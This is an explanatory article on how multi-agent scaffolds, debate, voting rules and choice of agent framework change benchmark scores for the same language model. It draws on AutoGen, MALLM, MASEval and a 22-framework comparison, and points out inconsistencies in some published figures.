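# How Multi-Agent Frameworks Change Benchmark Scores for the Same Model

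## What is being measured when several agents answer a benchmark question?

People who build or buy language models compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. But a language model only takes in text and produces more text. Other software, called the scaffold, puts each question into a prompt, sends it to the model, may run code or call the model again, and returns a final answer. The scaffold includes the prompts, tools, memory, control loop and message passing. Accuracy therefore describes the model and scaffold together, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

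Many scaffolds now use several agents. An agent is one model instance with its own prompt and message history, so a team of four agents may just be four conversations with the same model. Splitting the work this way doesn't change the model, but it can raise or lower the score.

### From question file to score

GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic, contains this problem: Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many does she sell in all? The reference answer is 72.

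In a bare model call, an evaluation program reads the question from a file, wraps it in a prompt and sends it to the model, along with settings such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) and a limit on output length. The model replies with a short paragraph saying that half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72. Only one of these numbers is the answer, so the program relies on answer extraction, a rule or a second model that finds the final answer in a long output. The program then compares the extracted number with the correct answer, 72, and marks the response correct.

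Microsoft's *Multi-Agent Debate*, a tutorial for the company's AutoGen library, uses the same problem, and its code shows how much a score can depend on answer extraction. The prompt asks for a single number inside double curly braces, and a search pattern then accepts only digits, with an optional minus sign and decimal part. If a model solved the problem but wrote "72 clips" or "$72" inside the braces, the pattern would find no match and the program would raise an error. Whoever runs the benchmark then has to decide whether to mark the answer wrong, retry or leave the question out, and that choice can change the same model's accuracy.

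*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a ready-made pair of agents, an assistant and a user proxy. The assistant uses a language model with a long system message, a set of standing instructions that precede the question. It is instructed to write code, correct the code if it fails, and reply with TERMINATE once the task is done. The user proxy stands in for the human user. In a run without human input, it executes any code it receives and sends back the output. On Natalia's problem, the assistant might write two lines of Python, the user proxy would run them and return 72, and the assistant would state the answer and end the conversation.

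AutoGen uses the word "agent" more loosely than the definition above, since its user proxy need not contain a model. A "two-agent" AutoGen score can therefore come from one model that has a Python interpreter and is allowed to retry.

Whether Natalia's 72 is marked correct can now also depend on the system message, the packages on the machine that runs the code, the cap on automatic replies, and which message the scorer extracts the answer from (the last one may contain only the stop word). A small fault can make an attempt fail. Wu and colleagues gave two hard competition problems, three times each, to AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent program, with GPT-4 as the model. It failed all six attempts because the code it wrote had no print statement to display the results. The AutoGen pair, also with GPT-4, succeeded in five of six attempts.

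### Design, framework and test setup

When a multi-agent score is higher or lower than expected, the cause may be the orchestration design, the framework or the test setup. Published comparisons often do not separate these causes.

The orchestration design specifies which agents exist, who reads whose messages, for how many rounds, and how the system reaches a final answer. In one such design, multi-agent debate, agents answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise over one or more rounds, and an aggregator (a vote, a consensus rule or a judge model) reduces their answers to one. The assistant and user proxy form another design. One could describe either design without naming any software.

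A framework, such as AutoGen, LangGraph, CrewAI or smolagents, is a reusable software library for building scaffolds. It carries out the design and, in practice, also fills in whatever the designer left open. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) implemented the same designs in three frameworks and kept each framework's own system prompts, way of attaching tools and error handling. Among models of similar price and capability, the choice of framework mattered about as much as the choice of model.

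Microsoft's guide for developers moving from AutoGen to its successor library lists several such defaults. AutoGen's standard assistant makes one round of tool calls unless the developer raises a limit, while the successor's agent keeps calling tools until it can give a final answer. AutoGen's assistant also keeps its conversation history between runs, whereas the successor's agent does so only if the developer supplies a session. If an evaluator sent a thousand questions to one AutoGen assistant without resetting it, the earlier questions would stay in its context, while the same loop in the newer library would present each question without the earlier ones.

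The test setup is the part of an evaluation outside the agents: the question set, the limits on time or tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), answer extraction, scoring, and the handling of failed runs. Differences in setup are easy to miss because they are buried in research code. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) put more than twenty multi-agent methods into one codebase. They noticed that the original code for MapCoder, a multi-agent programming method, used a prepared version of a coding benchmark that included example test cases. They dropped that version so that every method would start from the same text.

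Answer extraction can also be part of the scaffold. In Microsoft's debate tutorial, every solver agent searches for curly braces in every round, so one badly formatted message can raise an error before any vote takes place.

Six question sets come up repeatedly in the comparisons that follow:

- GSM8K: grade-school arithmetic word problems, each with a single number as its answer.
- MATH: competition mathematics at five levels of difficulty, where the answer may be a fraction or an algebraic expression.
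- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard): 23 varied reasoning tasks on which earlier language models had fallen short of the average human rater.
- HumanEval: short Python functions that the model writes from a description and that unit tests then check.
- GAIA: questions for a general AI assistant, at three levels of difficulty, many of which call for web search, file reading or other tools.
- BrowseComp: questions with short answers that are hard to find without long, persistent web browsing.

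### AutoGen as a library and as a label

Microsoft Research developed AutoGen with collaborators at Pennsylvania State University, the University of Washington and Xidian University. In *AutoGen*, a talk about the project, Wang compared it to PyTorch, a widely used deep learning toolkit. Wang said the team developed AutoGen inside FLAML, an open-source project, before moving it to its own repository in October 2023.

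Wu and colleagues call the basic unit a conversable agent. It can send and receive messages and may draw on a language model, a human, a tool or a mixture of these. When it receives a message, it replies automatically, and the exchange continues until a stopping condition is met. Larger teams can use group chat, in which a manager component repeatedly picks a speaker, collects its response and broadcasts it to the whole group.

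According to Microsoft's documentation, developers can use AutoGen to implement any multi-agent design pattern, and the debate tutorial is one example. Wu and colleagues built two different systems for ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. One had an agent that proposed plans and another that carried them out. The other added a third agent, which supplied common-sense reminders (for instance, that one must pick up an object before examining it) whenever the system seemed stuck in a loop of errors. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the extra agent improved performance by 15% on average over 134 tasks. Both systems are "AutoGen", so a reader could not tell from the name alone which score to expect.

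In comparison tables, though, the name often stands for something much narrower. Huang and colleagues describe AutoGen as mainly two-agent role-play between a user and an assistant, and they list debate systems separately. For their own "AutoGen" row, they wrote a basic conversational workflow with code execution and memory, following examples in the AutoGen paper and the documentation for version 0.2. A low score in that row is evidence against that workflow, but it is only weak evidence about what another team could build with the same library and no evidence about debate.

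The version number matters too. Microsoft rebuilt the library around asynchronous, event-driven messages in version 0.4, released in January 2025. In its announcement, *AutoGen v0.4*, Microsoft acknowledged that users had struggled with the old architecture and its limited debugging tools. Two papers that both tested "AutoGen" may therefore have run quite different code.

Microsoft (2025) introduced Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen, on 1 October 2025, and Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 on 3 April 2026. The framework keeps the orchestration patterns that emerged from Microsoft's research and AutoGen: sequential, concurrent, handoff, group chat, and Magentic-One, in which a lead agent directs specialists. Debate is not one of these named patterns, so developers who want it have to build it themselves. AutoGen remains available, but according to a notice in Microsoft's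 *AutoGen* repository, it is in maintenance mode, managed by the community, and will get no new features. Microsoft directs new users to Agent Framework. In VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, Microsoft promised to continue bug fixes and security patches.

### The original result on MATH

In 2023, Wu and colleagues reported an early case of a large gain on MATH without a change of model. They ran the ready-made pair of agents on all 5,000 test problems, using GPT-4 with SymPy, a Python package for algebra, preinstalled. The pair solved 69.48% of the problems and plain GPT-4 solved 55.18%, a difference of about 715 problems.

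The single-agent baseline here was plain GPT-4, the same model the AutoGen pair used. Unlike the baseline, the pair could run Python, see the error messages and try again, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from having two agents and how much from having an interpreter. One agent with the same instructions and the same access to code as the pair would have been a more informative baseline.

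However, access to code does not guarantee a gain. Wu and colleagues also tested a single agent from the LangChain library that could run Python, using a smaller set of 120 problems from the hardest level, and it did worse than plain GPT-4. This may be partly because its designers mainly had models older than ChatGPT in mind. In preliminary trials on mathematics problems, MetaGPT, a multi-agent system for software development, would start developing software to address the problem and usually never solve it.

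Debate also scored below plain GPT-4 on the 120 problems, so Wu and colleagues left it out of the full run. They had adapted another team's code, in which an affirmative agent and a negative agent argue before a moderator, and none of the three has tools. The paper that introduced AutoGen thus treats debate as an unsuccessful rival method. That ranking is weak evidence, since 120 problems is a small sample and the debate system could not check its arithmetic by running code.

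A conversation between agents can also call the model several times for each problem, and the extra calls may help whether or not the agents gain anything from talking to each other. A compute-matched comparison controls for this by giving both methods the same number of model calls or tokens. In Microsoft's debate tutorial, four solvers answer Natalia's problem over three rounds. This takes twelve model calls, compared with one for the bare approach, and all twelve outputs give 72. An evaluator could instead use twelve calls for self-consistency, which samples twelve independent answers from the model and takes the most common one.

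## How do debate and voting turn many answers into one?

The four solvers in Microsoft's debate tutorial, labelled A to D, all use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. A fifth agent, the aggregator, uses no model and only sends out the question and counts the votes.

### The debate procedure

The tutorial's code works as follows:

1. The aggregator puts the question into a prompt that asks for an explanation and a single number, and sends it to all four solvers.
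2. Each solver answers without seeing the others' work. Its system message sets a limit of 100 words.
3. Each solver sends its whole solution, not just the number, to two neighbours. The links form a ring: A to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A.
4. Once a solver has both neighbours' solutions, it copies them into a new prompt, repeats the original question, and calls the model again. The solver's own earlier prompts and answers stay in its history.
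5. The solvers repeat steps 3 and 4 once more, so each gives one independent answer and two revised ones. Only the last number goes to the aggregator.
6. The aggregator returns the number that occurs most often.

The tutorial's text links A to B and C, but its diagram and code link A to B and D. In the code, A and C never receive each other's answers directly, so A's first answer can influence C only through B or D, which takes both exchanges.

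Some details of the code would affect a benchmark run. The vote compares text, so "72" and "72.0" count as different answers. If the solvers split two against two, the code takes whichever answer comes first in a Python set, and that order can change between runs. The solvers also never reset their round counter. If the same solvers received a second question, the counter would go from three to four, the check for "equals three" would never succeed, and the solvers would keep exchanging answers without voting. Running the tutorial on all of GSM8K therefore requires new solvers for each question or a change to the code.

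The debate method goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo over two rounds, and every agent read all the others' answers. In one of their problems, two agents had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent answered 225 and the second answered 595, which is correct, so a vote at that point would have ended in a tie. After they read each other's solutions, the first changed its answer to 560 and the second kept 595. One round later, both gave 595.

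On 100 GSM8K problems, a single agent scored 77.0%, or 75.0% when it critiqued its own answer. A majority vote among agents that didn't exchange answers scored 81.0%, and debate scored 85.0%. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so debate's lead over the vote could easily be due to chance. The gap was much wider on arithmetic expressions with six numbers, where the vote scored 69.0% and debate 81.8%. Du and colleagues found that the agents almost always converged on one answer, though sometimes a wrong one. Prompts that made the agents slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

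AutoGen's ring comes from *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* by Li, Du and colleagues (2024), who wanted to reduce how much text agents had to read. They ran six GPT-3.5 agents on 100 GSM8K problems. The ring scored 84.5%, the same as full connection, where every agent reads all the others' solutions, and used 43.6% fewer input tokens. On 100 algebra problems, the ring scored 66.0% and full connection scored 64.0%, a difference within the reported spread. Each agent reads two of the five others in a ring of six, but two of three in AutoGen's ring of four, so the tutorial's saving must be smaller. The ring may not be special, since *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) reports better cost-efficiency in sparse debates from simply assigning each agent distinct peers at random.

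Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, give a general definition for N agents and T rounds. In round 1, each agent i samples an answer y(i, 1) from the model. In each later round t, it produces

y(i, t) = D(x, R(t)),

where x is the question, R(t) contains all the answers from the previous round, and D is the model with a prompt to revise. The output is the most frequent answer in round T. With T = 1 there is no revision, and the procedure is self-consistency. Debate thus adds a revision step before the vote (whether that step improves on the vote alone is disputed), and both methods depend on how votes add up.

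### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. With an odd number of votes n, the majority is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of n. For three votes this is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. A model that is right 60% of the time reaches 64.8% with three votes and 68.3% with five. A model that is right 40% of the time falls to 35.2% with three and 31.7% with five. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already favours.

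Adding a fourth vote doesn't improve accuracy here. When each vote has a 60% chance of being right, four votes split evenly on 34.6% of questions, and if a coin toss settles the ties, accuracy stays at 64.8%. Four solvers, the number AutoGen uses, would be a poor choice for independent votes on yes-or-no questions.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. The table below assumes that the model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, again with two possible answers.

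| Votes per question | Easier half | Harder half | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 12.6% | 54.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

Five votes raised accuracy on the easier half by 14 points and lowered it on the harder half by almost as much, so overall accuracy only moved from 55.0% to 55.3%. Overall accuracy also rises and then falls as votes are added, so a team of three agents could beat a team of seven on the same benchmark with the same model.

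In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) observed such a rise and fall in accuracy in practice as the number of calls grew. They had GPT-3.5 judge 500 claims from AVERITEC, a fact-checking benchmark with four possible verdicts, and took a majority vote over 2 to 1,000 calls. With more calls, accuracy kept improving on the easy questions but kept getting worse on the hard ones.

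### Scattered errors and shared errors

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. It only needs more votes than any other answer, which is called a plurality. Chen and colleagues define the difficulty of a question as

d = (probability of the likeliest wrong answer) − (probability of the right answer),

and prove that, as the number of independent votes grows, the vote settles on the right answer when d is negative and on a wrong one when d is positive. On one AVERITEC claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so more votes made failure more certain. If no single wrong answer had reached 34%, more votes would have led to the right one.

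The effect can be large even with five votes. A model that is right 40% of the time falls to 31.7% if all its errors land on the same wrong answer, as above. If no two errors match, two correct votes are enough to win, and a single correct vote has a one-in-five chance of winning a random tie-break. Accuracy then rises to 71.5%. Voting is therefore probably more useful on GSM8K, where a wrong answer can be any number, than on a test with four options.

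In practice, errors often coincide. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results. The answer they agreed on was wrong in 48% of those results. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but its majority accuracy was slightly higher, at 52% against GPT-4.1's 48%. More samples would hardly help GPT-4.1 on questions where its samples agree on a wrong answer, because most of its votes already go to that answer.

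Different models also share errors, so mixing them may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. On tests with three wrong options, the two models chose the same one substantially more often than the third of the time expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

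There are also questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 5.2% of problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, were missed by every model tested, so any method that picks one of the models' answers can score at most 94.8%. But on GPQA Diamond, each of 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. Debate can in principle exceed such a limit because agents may write new answers. Du and colleagues saw cases where every agent started out wrong and the group still reached the right answer.

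### The settings behind a "debate" score

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *MALLM*, present a research framework that offers 144 versions of debate. These come from combining three kinds of persona, three response styles, four patterns of communication and four decision rules. Even that leaves out several choices that affect the score. Someone who runs a debate has to set the following, or accept whatever the library or example code contains:

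- Number of agents: Microsoft's tutorial uses four, Du and colleagues mostly three, and Zhu and colleagues five.
- Rounds: the tutorial fixes three, counting the independent answers as the first. Zhu and colleagues ran five.
- Temperature: the tutorial's code sets none, so the provider's default applies. Li and colleagues lowered it to 0.25 on text mathematics problems to steady their results, while Zhu and colleagues used 1.0. Even at 1.0, five first answers from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, contained only 1.45 different answers on average.
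- Who sees what: agents may read everyone's messages, only their neighbours' or only the previous speaker's. MALLM's default also limits how far back they can read, to two turns.
- Response style: agents may reply neutrally, look for faults, or share reasoning while withholding their answers. With Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, these styles scored 58.6%, 61.4% and 52.2% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.
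- Tie-breaking: the tutorial's choice is arbitrary. MALLM adds another round of discussion and a new vote, and falls back on the first agent's answer if the limit on rounds runs out.
- Early stopping: a debate may run for a fixed number of rounds or end as soon as enough agents agree.
- Final decision: the system may take a vote, wait for consensus, or let a judge model choose an answer or write a new one.

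A framework can combine the last two settings. The example in the *Multi-Agent Debate* guide for AgentScope, another agent framework, has two debaters who speak in a fixed order and a moderator who decides after each round whether the debate has produced the correct answer. This debate pattern has the same name as AutoGen's but has no vote and no fixed number of rounds.

Which messages each agent can see seems to affect how quickly the agents agree more than how accurate their answers are. Becker and colleagues compared MALLM's four communication patterns on StrategyQA with Llama 3 70B, a larger version of the same model. Scores ranged only from 60.8% to 62.9%, with standard deviations of one to three points over five runs. Agents that could read every message reached consensus after 1.75 turns on average, compared with 2.61 when each saw only the previous message.

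### Voting against consensus

The most detailed test of decision rules is by Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*. They used MALLM with three agents, each with an automatically written expert persona, and held the model, prompts and questions fixed while they changed the rule. Three of the rules required consensus among more than half, more than 66% or all of the agents. The other four were votes:

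- Simple: each agent casts one vote.
- Ranked: each agent orders the solutions.
- Cumulative: each agent divides points among them. (The paper's description allows 25 points, but the prompt it prints allows 10.)
- Approval: each agent accepts as many solutions as it likes.

Kaesberg and colleagues ran each rule three times on samples from six benchmarks. MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA mainly test knowledge. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers are not in the passage. StrategyQA questions take several reasoning steps, and MuSR consists of long murder mysteries. The table gives average scores in per cent and leaves out approval voting, as they did. The SQuAD 2.0 score measures word overlap with the reference answer, and the other scores are accuracy.

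| Benchmark | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude from their 8B results that voting is better for reasoning, by an average of 13.2 points, and consensus is better for knowledge, by 2.8. The reasoning average is misleading because nearly all of it comes from SQuAD and MuSR, while the difference on StrategyQA is only 0.2 points. On MuSR, the 8B model often failed to follow the prompt, both when it answered alone and under the consensus rules. The 70B model did not have this problem, and with it voting went from 26 points ahead of consensus on MuSR to slightly behind. The 8B result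 on MuSR therefore seems to reflect problems with instructions and answer formats more than how groups reason. With the 70B model, voting's average advantage on the three reasoning benchmarks drops to 4.4 points, all of it from SQuAD, and consensus's advantage on knowledge drops to 0.7.

The SQuAD gap persisted, at about 13 points for both models. In the 8B runs, voting did better on questions that had an answer in the passage, and consensus did better at recognising those that had none. Which rule scores higher therefore depends partly on the benchmark's mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

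The decision rule also affected how long agents debated. Agents had to talk for three rounds before voting, whereas consensus could end a debate at once. Debates averaged 3.38 rounds with voting and 1.42 with consensus, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the decision rule.

A small procedural choice, such as using approval voting, can lower scores considerably. Agents tended to approve everything, and on MMLU, 59% of the small model's debates still had no winner after five rounds. On StrategyQA, the 70B model scored 81.2% with simple voting and 46.4% with approval voting. Guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the evaluation probably marked many undecided debates as wrong, even though the stated rule was to fall back on the first agent's answer.

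### More rounds, more agents and independent drafts

Kaesberg and colleagues also varied the number of discussion rounds before the vote from one to ten, using three agents and simple voting on StrategyQA. Accuracy drifted slightly down, except for a sudden rise at the tenth round. When they kept the discussion at three rounds and increased the number of agents from one to ten, accuracy drifted slightly up. Both trends are weak, and each extra agent adds model calls.

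Du and colleagues had found that extra rounds had the opposite effect on arithmetic, where accuracy improved up to the fourth round and then levelled off. Both results can be right, because an agent can check a sum by redoing it, whereas a long discussion of a general-knowledge question gives agents more chances to drift off task. Kaesberg and colleagues saw this drift in some of their transcripts.

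Larger gains came from making the agents answer separately at the start. By default, agents in MALLM speak in turn, so the second has already read the first one's answer and often just polishes it. When every agent had to write its own first draft, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average. It rose by 7.4 points across the voting rules with a stricter version that Kaesberg and colleagues call Collective Improvement, in which agents draft separately and then all see, at the same time, only one another's solutions from the previous round. Du and colleagues used a very similar procedure in 2023, as does AutoGen's tutorial. Both rely on independent first answers, which MALLM's default debate lacks.

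## How much does the framework alone change the score?

Frameworks differ in defaults such as MALLM's turn-taking, so two teams could build what they think is the same system on the same model and still get different scores. To measure this, researchers keep the model and orchestration design fixed and change only the framework. Some studies find that the framework hardly changes the score unless something breaks, while others find that it changes the score about as much as switching between similar models.

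### The same two agents in 22 frameworks

The broadest comparison is by Rasheed, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks*. They chose 22 popular, actively developed frameworks from 1,200 GitHub repositories. In each one, they set up the same two agents, a solver that works through the question step by step and a verifier that checks and refines the solver's answer. Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at temperature zero and could search the web. Every framework had the same prompts and the same token limits, which were 1,200 for BBH and GSM8K and 1,024 for ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

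The table shows accuracy in per cent. Its first row combines the thirteen frameworks with the highest means.

| Framework | BBH | GSM8K | ARC | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen frameworks | 89.16–91.06 | 44.21–44.57 | 89.56–92.67 | 74.57–75.94 |
| CrewAI | 78.91 | 42.82 | 91.51 | 71.08 |
| MetaGPT | 72.75 | 0.00 | 91.60 | 54.78 |
| Mastra | – | 32.46 | 90.77 | 41.08 |
| AutoGen | 24.08 | 4.55 | 90.94 | 39.86 |
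| PraisonAI | 20.30 | 4.66 | 86.49 | 37.15 |
| Agency-Swarm | 34.57 | 37.58 | 27.51 | 33.22 |
| Upsonic | – | 43.29 | 67.61 | 23.63 |
| TaskWeaver | 13.88 | 7.92 | 18.70 | 13.50 |
| Camel | – | – | 8.75 | – |

The mean scores of the top thirteen frameworks are within 1.4 points of each other. (The number is twelve in the paper's text, but its table has thirteen rows in that range.) The group includes LangGraph, LangChain, Google's ADK and OpenAI's Agents SDK, which organise agents in quite different ways. Rasheed and colleagues sensibly treat this as a plateau rather than a ranking.

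The other nine frameworks did worse, some by more than any difference in reasoning could plausibly explain. Most ARC questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, yet TaskWeaver scored 18.70% and Camel 8.75%. Every framework used GPT-5.2, with the same knowledge of science, so many answers must have been missing or in a form that the scorer couldn't read. TaskWeaver also averaged only 0.91 seconds per BBH question, while the top thirteen frameworks took between three and six, which suggests that many of its attempts ended before the model had worked out an answer. MetaGPT's zero on GSM8K looks like a similar fault, although the paper does not explain it.

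### How a run fails

Rasheed and colleagues trace the worst results to three related problems: growing context, repeated retries and exhausted quotas. All three start from the fact that a model remembers nothing between calls. To continue a conversation, the framework has to send the earlier messages again. If the first prompt has p tokens and each exchange adds m more, then K calls send a total of

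K·p + m·K(K − 1)/2 tokens.

With p = 600 and m = 200, two calls send 1,400 tokens and twenty calls send 50,000, so ten times as many calls send about 36 times as many tokens. Model providers limit how much an account can use, so a conversation that fails to stop can exhaust the quota and leave the remaining questions unanswered.

Rasheed and colleagues explain AutoGen's scores on BBH and GSM8K by saying that its agents kept exchanging messages until the run hit the quota and stopped early. AutoGen did as well as the top group on ARC, which may have needed less discussion. As an illustration, if AutoGen had matched that group's accuracy until the quota ran out, and every remaining question counted as wrong, it would have reached about a quarter of the questions in BBH and a tenth of those in GSM8K. However, the paper marks all three AutoGen benchmarks as complete and states that the team excluded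 failed runs, which is hard to reconcile with its explanation of the 4.55%.

The token figures don't clearly support the explanation either. AutoGen's recorded use on GSM8K averages 865 tokens per question, slightly less than LangGraph's 921, although AutoGen took more than twice as long. AutoGen may have used more tokens than the log shows, because the software didn't record usage when an attempt failed. The totals listed for each framework add up to about 0.32 billion tokens, whereas the whole study used 10.86 billion input tokens. Most of the rest probably went into failed runs.

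According to Rasheed and colleagues, Camel had trouble with memory because it built contexts too large for the model, shortened them to fit, and then overran the limit again. Each round of shortening and splitting led to more model calls but little usable output. The researchers stopped the BBH run by hand after almost 267 hours. Camel also failed to finish GSM8K after 73 hours.

Upsonic's problem began at answer extraction. When the output didn't match the expected format, the framework kept calling the model until it did. It also added earlier prompts, outputs and instructions to the context, so each retry could cost more than the one before. Running Upsonic cost $1,434.20 in one day, 45% of the cost of the entire study. It finished GSM8K, but the researchers stopped its BBH run.

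Two of the figures for Upsonic look wrong. The paper reports about 4.78 million tokens for that day, but LangGraph used 6.9 million on GSM8K alone, at a cost of $12.42. At the study's average price, $1,434 would buy nearly five billion tokens, so the reported count may be too low by a factor of a thousand. Upsonic's mean of 23.63% is also inconsistent with its scores. It is possible only if the GSM8K score was 3.29% instead of the printed 43.29% and the unfinished BBH run counted as zero.

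These failures may be partly due to configuration. Rasheed and colleagues describe AutoGen's agents as chatting without a rule for when to stop, but developers can set one, such as a cap on the number of messages. A later industry test suggests that neither AutoGen nor Camel has to run out of control. Dilmegani, in *Top 13 Open-Source Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran five tasks 100 times each in every framework, using Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model. A thousand runs cost $1.80 with AutoGen, $1.45 with Camel and $1.74 with CrewAI. The tasks were different, so these figures don't refute the earlier failures, but they make it risky to treat AutoGen's 39.86% as a fixed property of the library.

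### Why 44% on GSM8K is probably a fault in the test

The top thirteen frameworks all scored about 44% on GSM8K. Rasheed and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in multi-step arithmetic that the frameworks inherit from GPT-5.2. This is hard to believe, because a single agent running GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far weaker model, solved 77% of a sample of 100 GSM8K problems in the 2023 debate experiments by Du and colleagues. Rasheed and colleagues also cite a score of 40.3% for GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. A model that can solve two-fifths of those problems should not fail more than half of a set of grade-school word problems.

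A fault in the shared test setup is a likelier cause. The extraction rule may have rejected correct numbers that came with a unit or a currency sign, or the scorer may have compared the number with the whole reference solution. The token limit may also have cut off some answers. These are guesses, but each would affect every framework in much the same way, and the thirteen scores differ by only 0.36 points. (The narrow range does not settle the matter by itself, since a real weakness of the model could also look the same everywhere.)

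Rasheed and colleagues released their code and the logs for each question. Reading a few dozen of the GSM8K answers marked wrong would probably show which explanation is right. Running GPT-5.2 without a framework through the same scorer would have been another simple check, but the study has no single-agent baseline. The team considered a one-agent setup in a pilot and dropped it because it could not test communication between agents.

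The paper's GSM8K questions also seem to come from the training set, which has 7,473 questions, instead of the 1,319-question test set that evaluators normally use. Dividing each framework's total tokens by its average per question gives about 7,470, and dividing total running time by average time gives nearly the same number. The paper's stated total of 16,495 tasks across the three benchmarks is also far too large for the test questions. If the paper did use the training set, its scores would not be comparable with published GSM8K results, and the 44% score would be even stranger, because models may well have seen these problems and their solutions during training.

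The same calculation suggests that the frameworks did not all answer the same ARC questions. For most of them, the running times imply about 2,250 questions, which matches the size of ARC's easier training set. For BabyAGI, Agent-zero, Google ADK, Agency-Swarm and Mastra, they imply about 3,370, which matches the easier and harder training sets combined. If this inference is right, a gap of a point or two on ARC may come entirely from the difference in questions, not from the framework.

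Other details also need correction or explanation:

- The abstract gives average scores of 89.80% on BBH, 44.35% on GSM8K and 89.56% on ARC for the frameworks that completed everything. These are LangGraph's scores. The averages over all nineteen such frameworks are 74.6%, 35.5% and 83.9%.
- The paper states that every question ran three times. The results imply about 336,000 attempts for a single pass, so three passes would need over a million model calls even if each attempt used only one. The paper reports 685,443.
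- The reported output comes to 83,196 tokens, or about one token for every eight calls. Agents that reason step by step must produce far more than this, so the count cannot cover everything the model wrote.
- A statistical test is supposed to show that frameworks with role-based agents differ significantly from one another. In fact it compares the three benchmarks, and so mainly confirms that GSM8K scores were lower than the others.

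The similarity between the frameworks' scores is more trustworthy than the GSM8K scores themselves. A shared scoring fault could hide differences between frameworks on GSM8K, but the BBH and ARC scores look normal, and the top thirteen frameworks are also within about two points of each other on BBH and about three on ARC. Most of these frameworks seem to be interchangeable for short questions that need little more than a solver and a checker, as long as the run finishes properly.

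### Three frameworks against three models

Emde and colleagues gave frameworks more room to differ in MASEval, where they fixed the agents, tools and step limits but not the built-in prompts and error handling. They crossed three frameworks (smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex) with three inexpensive models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). Each of the nine pairs then ran on three benchmarks, with two subject areas in each:

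- MACS tests whether agents can coordinate on business tasks, and the score is the share of goals they achieve.
- ConVerse has one agent attack another through conversation, and the score is the share of attacks that fail.
- MultiAgentBench tests cooperation on research and competition in bargaining.

Emde and colleagues compared the effects of framework and model choice by measuring the range between the best and worst scores. On the MACS travel tasks, Haiku scored 90.4 with smolagents, 68.3 with LangGraph and 59.5 with LlamaIndex, a range of 30.9 points. The ranges for Gemini and GPT-5-mini were 11.1 and 11.2, so the mean range across frameworks was 17.7. The researchers calculated the range across models in the same way, with the framework fixed.

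| Subject area | Mean range across frameworks | Mean range across models |
|---|---|---|
| MACS, travel | 17.7 | 23.6 |
| MACS, mortgages | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| ConVerse, travel | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| ConVerse, property | 16.0 | 17.6 |
| MultiAgentBench, research | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| MultiAgentBench, bargaining | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| Average | 12.4 | 14.2 |

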